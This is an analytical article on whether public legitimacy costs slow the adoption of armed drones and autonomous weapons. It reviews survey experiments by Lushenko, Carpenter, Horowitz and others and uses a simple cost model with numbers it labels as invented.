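# How Public Legitimacy Costs Constrain the Adoption of Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapons

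## What legitimacy costs are and how they could slow a weapon's adoption

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons and that a person flies from a distance. The United States first used one in a strike on 7 October 2001, in Afghanistan, according to *Drones, Afghanistan and Beyond*, a field study of drone use there. Paul Lushenko's *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) puts the number of countries with drones of some kind at more than 100. Militaries have also bought weapons that find targets by themselves and software that recommends targets to commanders. Supporters say these systems keep soldiers out of danger. Critics object to civilian deaths, to killing without risk to the attacker and, where a machine picks the target, to the loss of human judgement.

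A legitimacy cost is a loss that a government suffers because an audience thinks its use of a weapon is wrong. An audience is any group whose judgement can hurt the government, whether the home public, allies and host states, the population under attack, soldiers or suppliers. If a government uses armed drones or autonomous weapons, voters may turn against it, a host state may close a base, an ally may withhold intelligence, a supplier may refuse to sell, and the enemy may find recruits more easily. Many people have argued that these costs restrain governments. It is harder to establish whether they have measurably slowed the adoption of any weapon, or how useful they are to anyone who wants rules for military AI.

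### The weapons and the software

The American MQ-9 Reaper is a typical armed drone. A crew on the ground, often on another continent, steers it, watches its video and fires its missiles.

A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that waits over an area and destroys itself on its target. One example is the Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment. According to Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could keep chasing a target the operator had selected even if the data link failed, but soldiers mostly piloted the weapon themselves until the final dive. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 such weapons, which at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator's authorisation for each strike.

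The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The usual example is Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. Its user launches it towards an area, where it searches for enemy radar emissions and dives on the source. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares it with HARM, a homing missile for the same kind of target. HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles, whereas the Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. The longer the search, the less the person who launched the weapon knows about what it will hit. The main objection of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian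 body that promotes the laws of war, is that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

These categories overlap, since the Harpy is both a loitering munition and, on most accounts, an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons need not contain any AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts landmines as autonomous weapons, along with the close-in guns that ships use against incoming missiles.

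AI-assisted targeting means software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American military, combines drone video, satellite images and other feeds and marks possible targets for analysts to check. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapons because a person still decides. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that software is a weapon system in its own right if it fuses the sensor feeds, selects the targets and decides when to strike.

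Governments have not settled these boundaries. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Part of the difficulty is that operators can often choose how much autonomy a weapon uses. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can fly a whole mission and find targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. People who disapprove of autonomous weapons may therefore be unable to tell whether an army has used one.

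### Legitimacy, support and legality

For these costs, legitimacy means an audience's belief that a use of force is rightful. Philosophers also use the word for a moral standard that an authority meets or fails regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes that sense from the descriptive sense used here, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber. In the descriptive sense, the same strike can be legitimate in Ohio and illegitimate in Peshawar.

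Supporting a strike means wanting it to happen, which is different from regarding it as legitimate. *Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* reports an experiment in which US Army chaplains could regard strikes as legitimate and still support them less. A voter could also think a strike wrong but want it anyway because it spares soldiers. Lushenko (2023), in *Drone Strike Analyzing Public Perceptions of Legitimacy*, observes that most researchers have measured support and approval, and he argues that legitimacy matters at least as much for policy. If he is right, a poll showing a large majority in favour of drone strikes is weak evidence that a government will face no legitimacy costs for using them.

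A lawful strike can still be seen as illegitimate, because an audience may neither know nor care whether it complied with the law of war. Lushenko compares American and French drone strikes in Africa since 2019. Both countries used the same type of drone against the same sort of enemy, both killed civilians, and both were bound by the same law. Observers nevertheless criticised the American strikes for harming Africans and defended the French ones as necessary for regional security. Lushenko infers the public's view from the volume and tone of press coverage, which is a rough proxy, but the example makes a gap between law and reputation plausible. The Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions, does link law to public opinion by referring to "the dictates of public conscience", and campaigners against autonomous weapons have used it to argue that public revulsion should carry legal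 weight.

### From an event to a change of policy

Disapproval affects policy only if each of several steps occurs. People have to learn of an event, an audience has to judge it wrongful, and that audience has to be able to impose a cost. Decision-makers have to notice or expect that cost and change what they do in response.

The simplest reason a strike escapes public attention is that nobody reports it. In Lushenko's search, French strikes in Africa received 60 percent less media coverage than American ones. *Drones, Afghanistan and Beyond* describes how reporters turned to Pakistan and Iraq after 2003, leaving an information gap about drone use in Afghanistan, where the American campaign had begun. With autonomous weapons, a strike may also be public while the machine's part in it stays hidden. Bode and Watts, working from open sources, could not establish how much control operators exercise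 over loitering munitions.

People who learn of a strike may approve of it. Scholars have tied moral judgements of drones to soldiers' courage in sharing risk, soldiers' safety, and the protection of civilians. A single strike can satisfy one of these norms and violate another. Audiences also differ in what they lose, so a family in the tribal areas of Pakistan and a taxpayer in the United States have little reason to judge a strike the same way.

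An audience's influence also depends on its power, and a small audience with something to withhold may matter more than a large angry one. People under attack cannot vote in the attacker's elections, but they can stop giving information, shelter militants or join them. The claim that strikes create more militants or attacks than they prevent is called blowback, and the evidence for it is contested. The political scientist Michael Boyle listed four ways in which such operations can undo their own gains: popular backlash, counter-mobilisation by enemy networks, a legitimacy gap between the local population and its government, and lost leverage over that government. The field study of Afghanistan adapted his list and found that drone use had seriously undermined the local institutions through which communities in Nangarhar province resisted insurgents. Voters at home have a say in elections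 but usually vote on other issues. An ally can refuse a base, and a supplier can refuse a contract, though a competitor may take it.

Decision-makers can miss a legitimacy cost, blame it on something else, or anticipate it. Lushenko points out that the risk of harm to a country's reputation can shape its drone policy before any strike takes place. This makes legitimacy costs harder to measure, because a government that holds back in advance leaves no scandal to study. When there is no protest, the government may have held back for fear of it, or the public may not mind.

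Even a government that feels the legitimacy cost may not show restraint. It can put up with the criticism until it fades, have a partner carry out the strikes, or keep the next strike secret so that the public doesn't learn of it and object.

### Five decisions, and a simple inequality

A legitimacy cost might affect any of five decisions: whether to buy a weapon, whether to use it, under what rules, whether companies and other states will supply it, and whether to accept a treaty about it. Germany's years of argument before arming its drones concerned buying. President Barack Obama's May 2013 policy, which required near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians, concerned the rules for weapons that the United States already owned in quantity. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, concerned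 supply. An effect on each decision needs its own evidence, since a tighter rule on strikes does not show that anybody bought fewer drones.

For a single decision, the logic fits in one line. A government adopts a weapon when

B > M + L

where B is the military benefit, M the money cost and L the legitimacy cost, all in the same units and all as the government itself estimates them. L is an expected loss, so the chain above sits inside it. Suppose a full scandal would cost the government 240 points. Suppose also that there is one chance in two that the event becomes known, one in two that an audience which knows of it judges it wrongful, and one in two that an audience which condemns it can make the government pay. Then L is 240 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 30. These numbers, like all those that follow, are invented for illustration.

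| Situation | B | M | L | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 < 70 | does not adopt |
| Low threat, with a strict rule on use | 55 | 40 | 10 | 55 > 50 | adopts |
| High threat | 90 | 40 | 30 | 90 > 70 | adopts |

The audience's objection is equally strong under low and high threat, with L at 30 in both cases, but the rise in B under high threat outweighs it. The same calculation gives the length of the delay. If B starts at 30 and grows by 10 points a year, it reaches the money cost of 40 after one year and the full cost of 70 after four, so legitimacy delays adoption by three years. In general, the delay is L divided by the yearly growth in B. If a war makes B grow by 60 points a year, the same L delays adoption by six months.

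In the row with the strict rule, the government accepts a slightly less useful weapon (B falls from 60 to 55) in exchange for a much smaller legitimacy cost, and so adopts a weapon it would otherwise have refused. Lushenko cites a related argument by Doyle Hodges that when people contest the legitimacy of an American conflict, policymakers tend to adopt rules of restraint to win it back. A legitimacy cost can therefore lead a government to tighten the rules for a weapon and also to buy it sooner.

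In the inequality, L is the legitimacy cost of this weapon relative to whatever the government would otherwise do, so L can be negative if the alternative is a raid in which the government's own soldiers may die. Officials may choose drones partly because they expect less political opposition at home. L may also fall as the threat rises, since frightened people may forgive more.

### What would count as slowing

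Four things together would make a good case that legitimacy costs slowed a weapon's adoption. First, the delay or restriction should have a date, and that date should come after the disapproval that supposedly caused it, or after officials had begun to expect disapproval. Second, officials should give legitimacy as a reason in documents, preferably ones they did not write for publication. Third, a state with a similar threat, budget and access to the technology but less disapproval should have moved faster. Fourth, the rival explanations should fail, namely price, immature technology, low threat, and coalition politics, in which a small governing party blocks a purchase for bargaining reasons that have little to do with public opinion.

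Obama announced his new rules in 2013, after years of criticism, but they may have taken effect earlier. *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (Chapa 2025), a review of the book of that name by Lushenko and Shyam Raman, reports their claim that the policy took effect in 2011 and that the shift is visible in data on American strikes. If so, criticism from 2012 cannot have caused the change, and anyone who measures from the announcement starts too late.

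Policy documents can also leave the motive for a restriction unclear. The American directive on autonomous weapons is a dated restriction that requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Such attacks would be engineering failures, but they would also draw public condemnation, so it is impossible to tell from the text alone which concern mattered more.

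The way armies currently use autonomous weapons is the hardest pattern to interpret because it has more than one plausible explanation. According to the ICRC, armies generally aim these weapons only at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person supervising who can intervene. This looks like restraint, and the Harpy's age shows that someone could have built a more aggressive weapon. But a radar that broadcasts its position is also much easier for a machine to recognise than a fighter in a crowd, and autonomous systems remain vulnerable to hacking and to surroundings their designers did not foresee. Technical immaturity would produce much the same pattern even if public opinion had no effect. Distinguishing restraint from immaturity requires a case in which a government delayed adopting a weapon that worked, that it could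 afford and that it had a use for.

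## Survey experiments on drone strikes

Most Americans tell pollsters they approve of drone strikes. Gallup found 65 percent in favour of striking terrorists overseas in February 2013, and the Pew Research Center found 58 percent in favour of strikes on extremists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia in May 2015. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald cite both polls in *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They point out that such questions never mention an alternative, so the answers may reflect opinions about air strikes in general.

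A survey experiment avoids part of this problem. Each respondent reads one randomly assigned version of a story. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, any difference in their average answers that is too large to be luck must come from the wording. The method can show which features of a strike make people think it wrongful, including features that a government controls.

### Five versions of one strike

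For *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, Lushenko recruited 555 Americans in March 2021 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 548. Every participant read that "Country A" had used a drone to strike a terrorist in "Country B" who had been planning to attack Country A. The strike removed the terrorist but caused one civilian casualty. Lushenko chose one casualty because the recorded average for American strikes is between about a half and just over one.

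The control group learned almost nothing else. The other four groups also read a paragraph about Country A, which varied how it used drones and who approved its strikes. In the tactical version, Country A had few drones and preferred raids to strikes. In the strategic version, it had the most drones in the world, kept them at bases across the globe and preferred strikes to raids. Its strikes were also constrained either multilaterally, meaning that allies approved them, or unilaterally, meaning that only its own political leaders did. Respondents then rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10.

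| Version | Respondents | Difference from control | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical use, allies approve | 92 | +1.11 | 0.49 to 1.74 |
| Strategic use, allies approve | 107 | +0.27 | −0.33 to 0.87 |
| Tactical use, acts alone | 102 | +0.13 | −0.47 to 0.74 |
| Strategic use, acts alone | 120 | −0.11 | −0.70 to 0.47 |

The differences account for respondents' sex, education, politics and general views on force. If a group's interval includes zero, its result is not clearly different from that of the control group of 127. Only tactical strikes with allied approval clearly did better than the control group. Lushenko concludes that people judge use and constraint together.

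His figures more strongly support a simpler conclusion, that allied approval raised the rating on average across tactical and strategic use. The average increase was about 0.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4. Allied approval added 0.98 points when use was tactical and 0.38 when it was strategic. The 0.60 gap between those increases is the evidence for a combined effect, but it may be due to chance, since a rough calculation with groups this small puts its margin of error at about 0.9 points either way.

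Even that effect is hard to interpret, because the versions differed in more than who approved. Respondents who read about allied approval also read that the allies verified the intelligence, confirmed the target's location and took steps such as making sure the target was alone. Those who read about a country acting alone learned only that its leaders had a process for validating targets. Some of the 0.7 points may therefore reflect support for protecting civilians, regardless of who does it.

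Respondents' existing views on military force mattered more than any version of the strike. Lushenko asked how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that military force has a role to play in international affairs. Each step up the scale was associated with a rating 1.15 points higher, so a person who agreed rated the strike about 2.3 points higher than an otherwise similar person who disagreed. This difference is twice the effect of the best version of the strike.

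Lushenko also asked people to explain their answers. On average, only eight people per group mentioned soldiers' courage, and most wrote about keeping soldiers safe or protecting civilians. The sample was younger, more educated and whiter than the country's population, and he warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from it.

### Drones against other weapons

Everyone in that survey read only about drone strikes, so it cannot show whether the drone itself mattered. Schneider and Macdonald had already tested this in an experiment. In November 2015 they gave 2,148 Americans short scenarios about a planned air strike and asked whether it should use uncrewed aircraft, crewed aircraft, either or neither. Each scenario had a high-risk and a low-risk version, and the kind of risk varied.

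Danger to the aircrew had by far the largest effect, with 58 percent choosing drones when the enemy had strong air defences and 23 percent when it had none. Danger to civilians shifted preferences towards crewed aircraft. When civilians were reported near the target, 25 percent chose crewed aircraft and 16 percent chose drones, and twice as many people rejected both as when no civilians were nearby. In that case, 32 percent of respondents with military experience chose crewed aircraft, compared with 14 percent of the rest.

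Doubts about legality reduced support for all air strikes but did not shift support between drones and crewed aircraft. Across ten questions about real adversaries, drones led crewed aircraft by an average of 15 points, but most respondents chose "either" or "neither". CNAS concludes that Americans care less about the type of aircraft than critics of drones suppose. If that is right, much of the disapproval of drone strikes would apply to any bombing, and a government could not avoid it by switching to crewed aircraft.

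Many respondents also had the facts wrong. More than half failed to identify the Predator as an armed drone, and a fifth thought the F-16, a crewed fighter, had no pilot on board. Half believed that drones operate under different rules of engagement from other aircraft. Opinions based on so little knowledge could shift quickly in either direction if a strike became a scandal.

In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) used two earlier American survey designs in Europe. In 2022 they surveyed 1,083 Poles, 1,139 Germans and two samples of Italians, 5,485 people in all. Respondents read a mock news story in which al Qaeda's branch in Yemen had tried to bomb one of their country's airliners and their government planned to attack its bases. They rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should).

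The control group read that paratroopers would carry out the attack, and rated the plan 3.77 on average. A second group read that drones would carry it out, and rated it 4.00. A third group also read that using drones would put none of their own military personnel at risk, and rated it 4.06. The drone plans were rated about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) higher than the paratrooper plan, a difference the researchers call potentially negligible. Most of the difference came from the Polish respondents, and it was not statistically significant in Germany.

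The third group had taken in the message about risk but was no more supportive of the attack. Asked how likely the attack was to kill their own soldiers, people gave an average of 5.07 out of 7 for paratroopers, 3.99 for drones and 3.46 for drones with the reminder. Alparone and colleagues suggest that Vietnam and later wars have made Americans unusually sensitive to casualties, but they say that testing this would require an identical experiment in the United States. They also raise the possibility that people tolerate more risk when the target is al Qaeda.

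The last two groups read the same reminder and then a warning. One group was warned that drone strikes have often caused civilian casualties, the other that the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed ones. The warnings cut support by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, respectively. The researchers describe the first drop as more than one point, but given the spread of the answers, 0.27 standard deviations is about 0.6 points. That drop is still more than twice the gain in support from switching from paratroopers to drones. The second warning reduced support in every sample except the less representative of the two Italian ones.

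The most consistent finding in these surveys is that civilian harm lowers support for strikes. It did so in America, Italy, Poland and Germany, although the surveys used different wordings and offered different alternatives. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace tested how criticism by the United Nations and human rights groups affected support for American strikes. According to Peace Science Digest, criticism about law and civilian deaths moved opinion by around 7 percent, while criticism about military effectiveness did little. If that means percentage points, it would reduce the 58 percent support Pew found to 51 percent, so the digest's claim that the effect is more than enough to turn the majority against the strikes seems overstated.

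A reply to Kreps and Wallace on the political website openDemocracy asked whether the low number of American casualties influences Americans more than international law does. The CNAS figures on aircrew partly support that objection in the United States, but the European results suggest that it applies less well in Europe.

### Approval from abroad

Lushenko, Shyam Raman and Sarah Kreps compared American and French opinion of drone strikes in a survey of 1,800 people, which Hanchett (2022) summarised for Cornell University in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*. In both countries, international approval increased support for strikes and made them seem more legitimate. France submits its strikes to the United Nations for approval, while the United States typically does not. French respondents rated all unilateral strikes lower, including those by France, but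 Americans thought unilateral strikes by their own country more legitimate and more deserving of support.

Lushenko and Kreps examined the same contrast in more detail in a larger experiment, described in Brookings' *What makes a drone strike “legitimate” in the eyes of the public?* They assigned 914 Americans and 909 French people to a control group or to one of eight versions of a strike, which varied in whether its use was tactical or strategic, whether the constraint on it was unilateral or multilateral, and whether it harmed a civilian. The French rated tactical strikes with multilateral approval most legitimate whether or not there was a civilian casualty. Americans cared about multilateral approval only when a civilian was harmed. An American government might therefore see little reason to seek approval before a strike, and then lack it when a civilian casualty makes the public care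 about it.

Americans in this experiment rated strategic strikes the most legitimate, whereas respondents in March 2021 had given tactical strikes the highest rating. The two surveys used different samples and different wording. The 2021 survey described a strategic user as a country with a great many drones and bases, while the later one described it as a country whose leaders often used drones for targeted killing in pursuit of national objectives. Because the ranking changed when researchers described the category differently, it is a poor guide to what a government should expect from its voters.

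Soldiers may judge drone strikes by different standards than civilians do. In February 2024 researchers ran a related survey experiment with 283 US Army chaplains, who advise commanders on the morality of operations. The survey described strikes either in a declared theatre, with UN approval and American troops on the ground, or in an undeclared theatre with neither. The commanders in these scenarios required either near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, the standard in President Obama's 2013 rules, or only reasonable certainty.

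Chaplains rated the legality of strikes in undeclared theatres about 20 percent below the control group's rating under both the looser and the stricter standard. Their moral rating of these strikes was 18 percent below the control group's under the looser standard and 8 percent below under the stricter one, though that difference may be due to chance. Only strikes that met the stricter standard in a declared theatre scored above the control group, by about 7 percent on both legality and morality. In the previous section's invented example, a strict rule removed two thirds of the legitimacy cost. The chaplains' ratings suggest that a rule about civilian casualties reduces this cost less when a government's critics object to where it is fighting.

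### Do the questions measure legitimacy?

Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher, argues that experiments of this kind do not measure what they are meant to. In his review of the book in which Lushenko and Raman present the French and American survey, he first objects to the survey's use of the word "legitimate". Its instructions defined legitimacy as "how right or wrong you perceive the strike to be", but Chapa holds that legitimacy belongs to institutions and procedures, whereas right and wrong belong to acts. A person can accept a state's authority to use drones and still condemn one strike, or reject drone warfare as a practice and still think a particular strike permissible. Because the survey described Country X's general practice before asking about a single strike, he suspects that many people rated the practice instead.

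How serious this problem is depends on how legitimacy is defined. In the descriptive sense, a single strike can be legitimate, so asking whether it was right is a reasonable measure. Mixing the practice of drone strikes with a single strike is still a flaw, because readers can't tell from a rating of 6 which one the respondent was judging.

Chapa's second objection is that respondents knew too little to judge. They read that the target was "a terrorist" but were not told the person's rank, plans or likely victims, so they could not weigh the harm prevented against the harm done. They also read that strategic users strike "even if doing so erodes the sovereignty of other states", which he thinks signals disapproval before the question is asked. Much of this criticism does not apply to the 2021 survey. Its respondents knew that the terrorist was planning an attack on Country A, and its description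 of strategic use did not mention sovereignty.

He also thinks the categories do not fit real drone warfare well. The book defines a tactical strike as one that supports ground troops in a declared theatre, and a strategic strike as one outside a declared theatre that does not support ground troops. American drones in Afghanistan often hunted terrorist leaders inside a declared theatre, which fits neither category. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism could identify the purpose of 90 strikes there from 2015 to 2020, and 31 of them were for counterterrorism rather than to protect ground forces. Attacks by crewed jets can also meet the book's definitions, which are not specific to drones.

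His most damaging objection is "compared to what?" The control group also read about a drone strike, so the results show how people respond to allied approval or a civilian casualty, and would perhaps be the same for a bomb from an F-16. The objection applies equally to the 2021 survey, but not to every study. Schneider and Macdonald offered respondents crewed aircraft as an alternative, and Alparone and colleagues offered paratroopers. The responses suggest that the weapon makes a modest difference and civilian harm a larger one.

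In 2023, before Chapa's review appeared, Lushenko defended the general approach. He conceded that legitimacy is hard to measure and that critics find the empirical definition close to circular, since it counts a strike as legitimate if someone thinks it is. He replied that when scholars rely on their own judgement of what the public finds rightful, nobody can test or repeat their claims. That is a good reason to run surveys, but it does not answer the complaint about the missing comparison. The chaplains' experiment addressed another part of the problem by using separate questions on morality, legality and support, so it could detect the gap between legitimacy and support.

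### Do officials respond?

Even better survey questions would not show whether public opinion affects a government's decisions. Lushenko admits that the first wave of drone studies assumed the public can influence officials' preferences, "though they never actually prove this point". Other researchers have tried to test the link by running experiments on officials.

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a security crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage from going against the public. This is direct evidence that officials anticipate a political penalty, which is the hardest step to observe. In a second experiment, voters in Israel and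 the United States chose between parties or candidates with randomly assigned positions. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy, so politicians who fear a penalty over the use of force may be right.

*Atomic Responsiveness* reports a similar experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees in policy roles. The experiment varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike. High support made participants notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, and it also changed their beliefs about whether national leaders would order the strike. The effect was weaker when the scenario was retaliation for a nuclear attack. Perhaps officials who already see a strong reason to act give less weight to public opinion, much as a high military benefit can outweigh a legitimacy cost.

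In both experiments, public support made officials more inclined to use force. Since most Americans approved of drone strikes in the polls, the same responsiveness to opinion would have encouraged American officials to use them. It would restrain officials only if the public turned against the strikes, and the surveys suggest that civilian deaths are the most likely cause of such a change.

Officials may also need less persuading than the public, or worry about different things. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) argues that foreign policy elites know more than the public, so they may rely less on an international body's endorsement as a sign that a war is sensible. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) gave British parliamentarians and members of the public a scenario about automated nuclear threats. The public thought automation made accidental use more likely, but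 the parliamentarians did not. If officials do not share a public worry, public opinion can restrain them only if they expect a penalty for ignoring it.

These experiments probably overstate the link between public opinion and policy. Participants read a clear statement of what the public wanted, while officials normally have to guess. A comparison of surveys of 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 American adults found that leaders systematically misjudge the public's views on a wide range of foreign policy issues. Politicians may therefore misjudge whether a policy will cause a backlash.

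The Israeli parliamentarians were also deciding whether to use force in a crisis. A parliament votes on buying armed drones years before any strike, and usually with far less public attention, so its response may not be the same size.

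## Surveys and experiments on autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have long argued that most people are revolted by the idea of a machine deciding whom to kill. Human Rights Watch made this case in a 2012 report but had only anecdotes to support it. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) set out to measure the revulsion. Through the pollster YouGov, she asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about such weapons and invited them to explain why in their own words.

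In Carpenter's survey, 55 percent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were unsure. Nearly 40 percent of all respondents were "strongly opposed". Carpenter also tested the complaint that the phrase "killer robots" frightens people into opposition. Half of the sample read about "lethal robots" and the other half read dry military language, but their answers hardly differed. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, but they make up less than one percent of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include only a handful.

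Carpenter sorted the survey's written explanations in a longer openDemocracy account, *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* Opponents most often said that a machine cannot judge a situation as a person can. Many also mentioned accountability, empathy or the risk of error, and some called the idea terrifying. Supporters mostly hoped to protect American troops. An analysis on the political science site Good Authority found that few supporters mentioned foreign civilians, although some advocates of these weapons argue that machines would commit fewer war crimes.

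Campaigners then took the question abroad to put pressure on governments. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 poll of 18,795 people, of whom 22 percent were in favour. India was the most supportive country, with 50 percent in favour and 37 percent against, and Israel split evenly at 41 percent each. Human Rights Watch (2021) published another Ipsos poll, conducted in 28 countries in December 2020, which found 62 percent opposed and 21 percent in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, paid for this second poll. The sponsor had an interest in the result, but Carpenter had found a majority against the weapons without campaign money, and her wording test suggests that the choice of words did not produce that majority.

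### The public conscience and how to measure it

Campaigners wanted these numbers partly to support a legal argument based on the Martens Clause. States added the clause, named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens, to the rules for land warfare that they wrote at The Hague in 1899. In cases the rules do not cover, the clause keeps people under the protection of principles of international law that result from established usage, the laws of humanity and "the requirements of the public conscience". The 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions contain a similar passage. Campaigners rely on the clause because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret it, and some doubt that an opinion poll can show what the public conscience requires.

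The political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted that public revulsion was as solid as the polls implied. In 2015 he repeated a version of Carpenter's question and gave some respondents extra context. Among those who received none, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, reports that support reached 61 percent among respondents told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives. Support was 41 percent among those told that the weapons were for offensive use and worked no better, close to the 38 percent among people given no context. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

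Carpenter argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that researchers who want to know what people think should not lead them first, and should learn about context by asking respondents for their reasons. She also thought that the scenarios favoured the weapons, because they described possible advantages as facts and never mentioned that the machines might malfunction or kill civilians. Her most important objection was that conscience may restrain people even against their interests, so a survey that invites them to think only about military advantage shows how far they will depart from their moral views under pressure. She compared it to surveys on torture. Some Americans accept torture when a question assumes that it works, but a majority opposed it throughout the Bush years.

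Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that he had tested whether context changes opinion and had not tried to measure the public conscience directly. He noted that most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled view. He argued that politicians and campaigners will shape people's views as the subject becomes prominent, so an experiment with competing descriptions imitates what would happen anyway. He also argued that open questions are not neutral, because people who dislike all weapons will oppose autonomous ones for reasons unrelated to autonomy. In response to the charge of bias, he noted that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out a version in which they were less effective because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them,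 and he expected that version to increase opposition.

Carpenter replied that Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". She objected to his drawing a conclusion about the Martens Clause from an experiment about military necessity, not to survey experiments as such. Horowitz answered that nothing in the clause limits conscience to judgements that ignore consequences, and that someone who supports a weapon because it would spare civilians may be making a moral judgement.

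Carpenter wrote that 50 percent of respondents remained opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That figure cannot describe the people who read about both protection and superior performance, since 61 percent of them were in favour. It may come from another version or an average of several.

Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, explain how a scenario can hide what people think of a technology. In their example, people who have no idea what a "phased cyclotron" is may still agree that a government should use them to guard against terrorism, because the question is really about terrorism. Questions about saving soldiers have the same defect, since many weapons could save soldiers. They add that mentioning terrorists or threatened troops can make people angry, and that angry people judge more punitively. But they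 concede that a question without a scenario has its own problem, because people who know nothing about the subject may answer with the Terminator films in mind. They recommend describing what is distinctive about the weapon, which is that it finds and kills targets without a person's direct involvement.

Carpenter's questions are more useful to a lawyer who wants to know what people consider wrong. Horowitz's experiment is a better guide to the legitimacy cost a government would face for deploying an autonomous weapon, because the government will tell the public that the weapon protects soldiers and works better than the alternatives. The experiment still gives an incomplete forecast, since opponents would also address the public and talk about mistakes.

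### Mistakes, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, designed an experiment around three arguments against autonomous weapons: that they will hit the wrong people, that nobody will answer for the deaths, and that death by algorithm violates human dignity. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force suspected there was a training camp in a village, and its commander had to choose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target remotely and one whose computer program picks it. Either drone would keep the troops safe but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

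The researchers randomly varied what people read about that risk, then asked which drone the commander should use. Only 7 percent of the control group, who read nothing further, chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report odds ratios for the other versions. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The ratios and the 7 percent together give the approximate shares in the rest of this table.

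| Information about the risk of hitting civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Equal, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | about 16% |
| Somewhat higher for the human-piloted drone | about 60% |
| Much higher for the human-piloted drone | about 65% |

A small advantage in accuracy led a large part of the sample to switch to the autonomous drone, but almost all of the further change from a larger advantage could be due to chance. The rise from 7 to 13 percent is less certain because it disappears when the researchers weight the sample to match the population.

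That small rise does fit another finding. The researchers gave the control group's scenario to 300 other Americans, who estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the human-piloted one. Part of the aversion to autonomous weapons therefore comes from a belief about their accuracy, which evidence could change. But people who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to prefer the human pilot.

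Concern about responsibility had little effect on people's choices. The promise that officers would be held accountable made a difference well within the range of chance. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it was harder to hold anyone legally responsible for civilian deaths when the drone was autonomous, but they were no more likely than other respondents to prefer the human pilot. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice.

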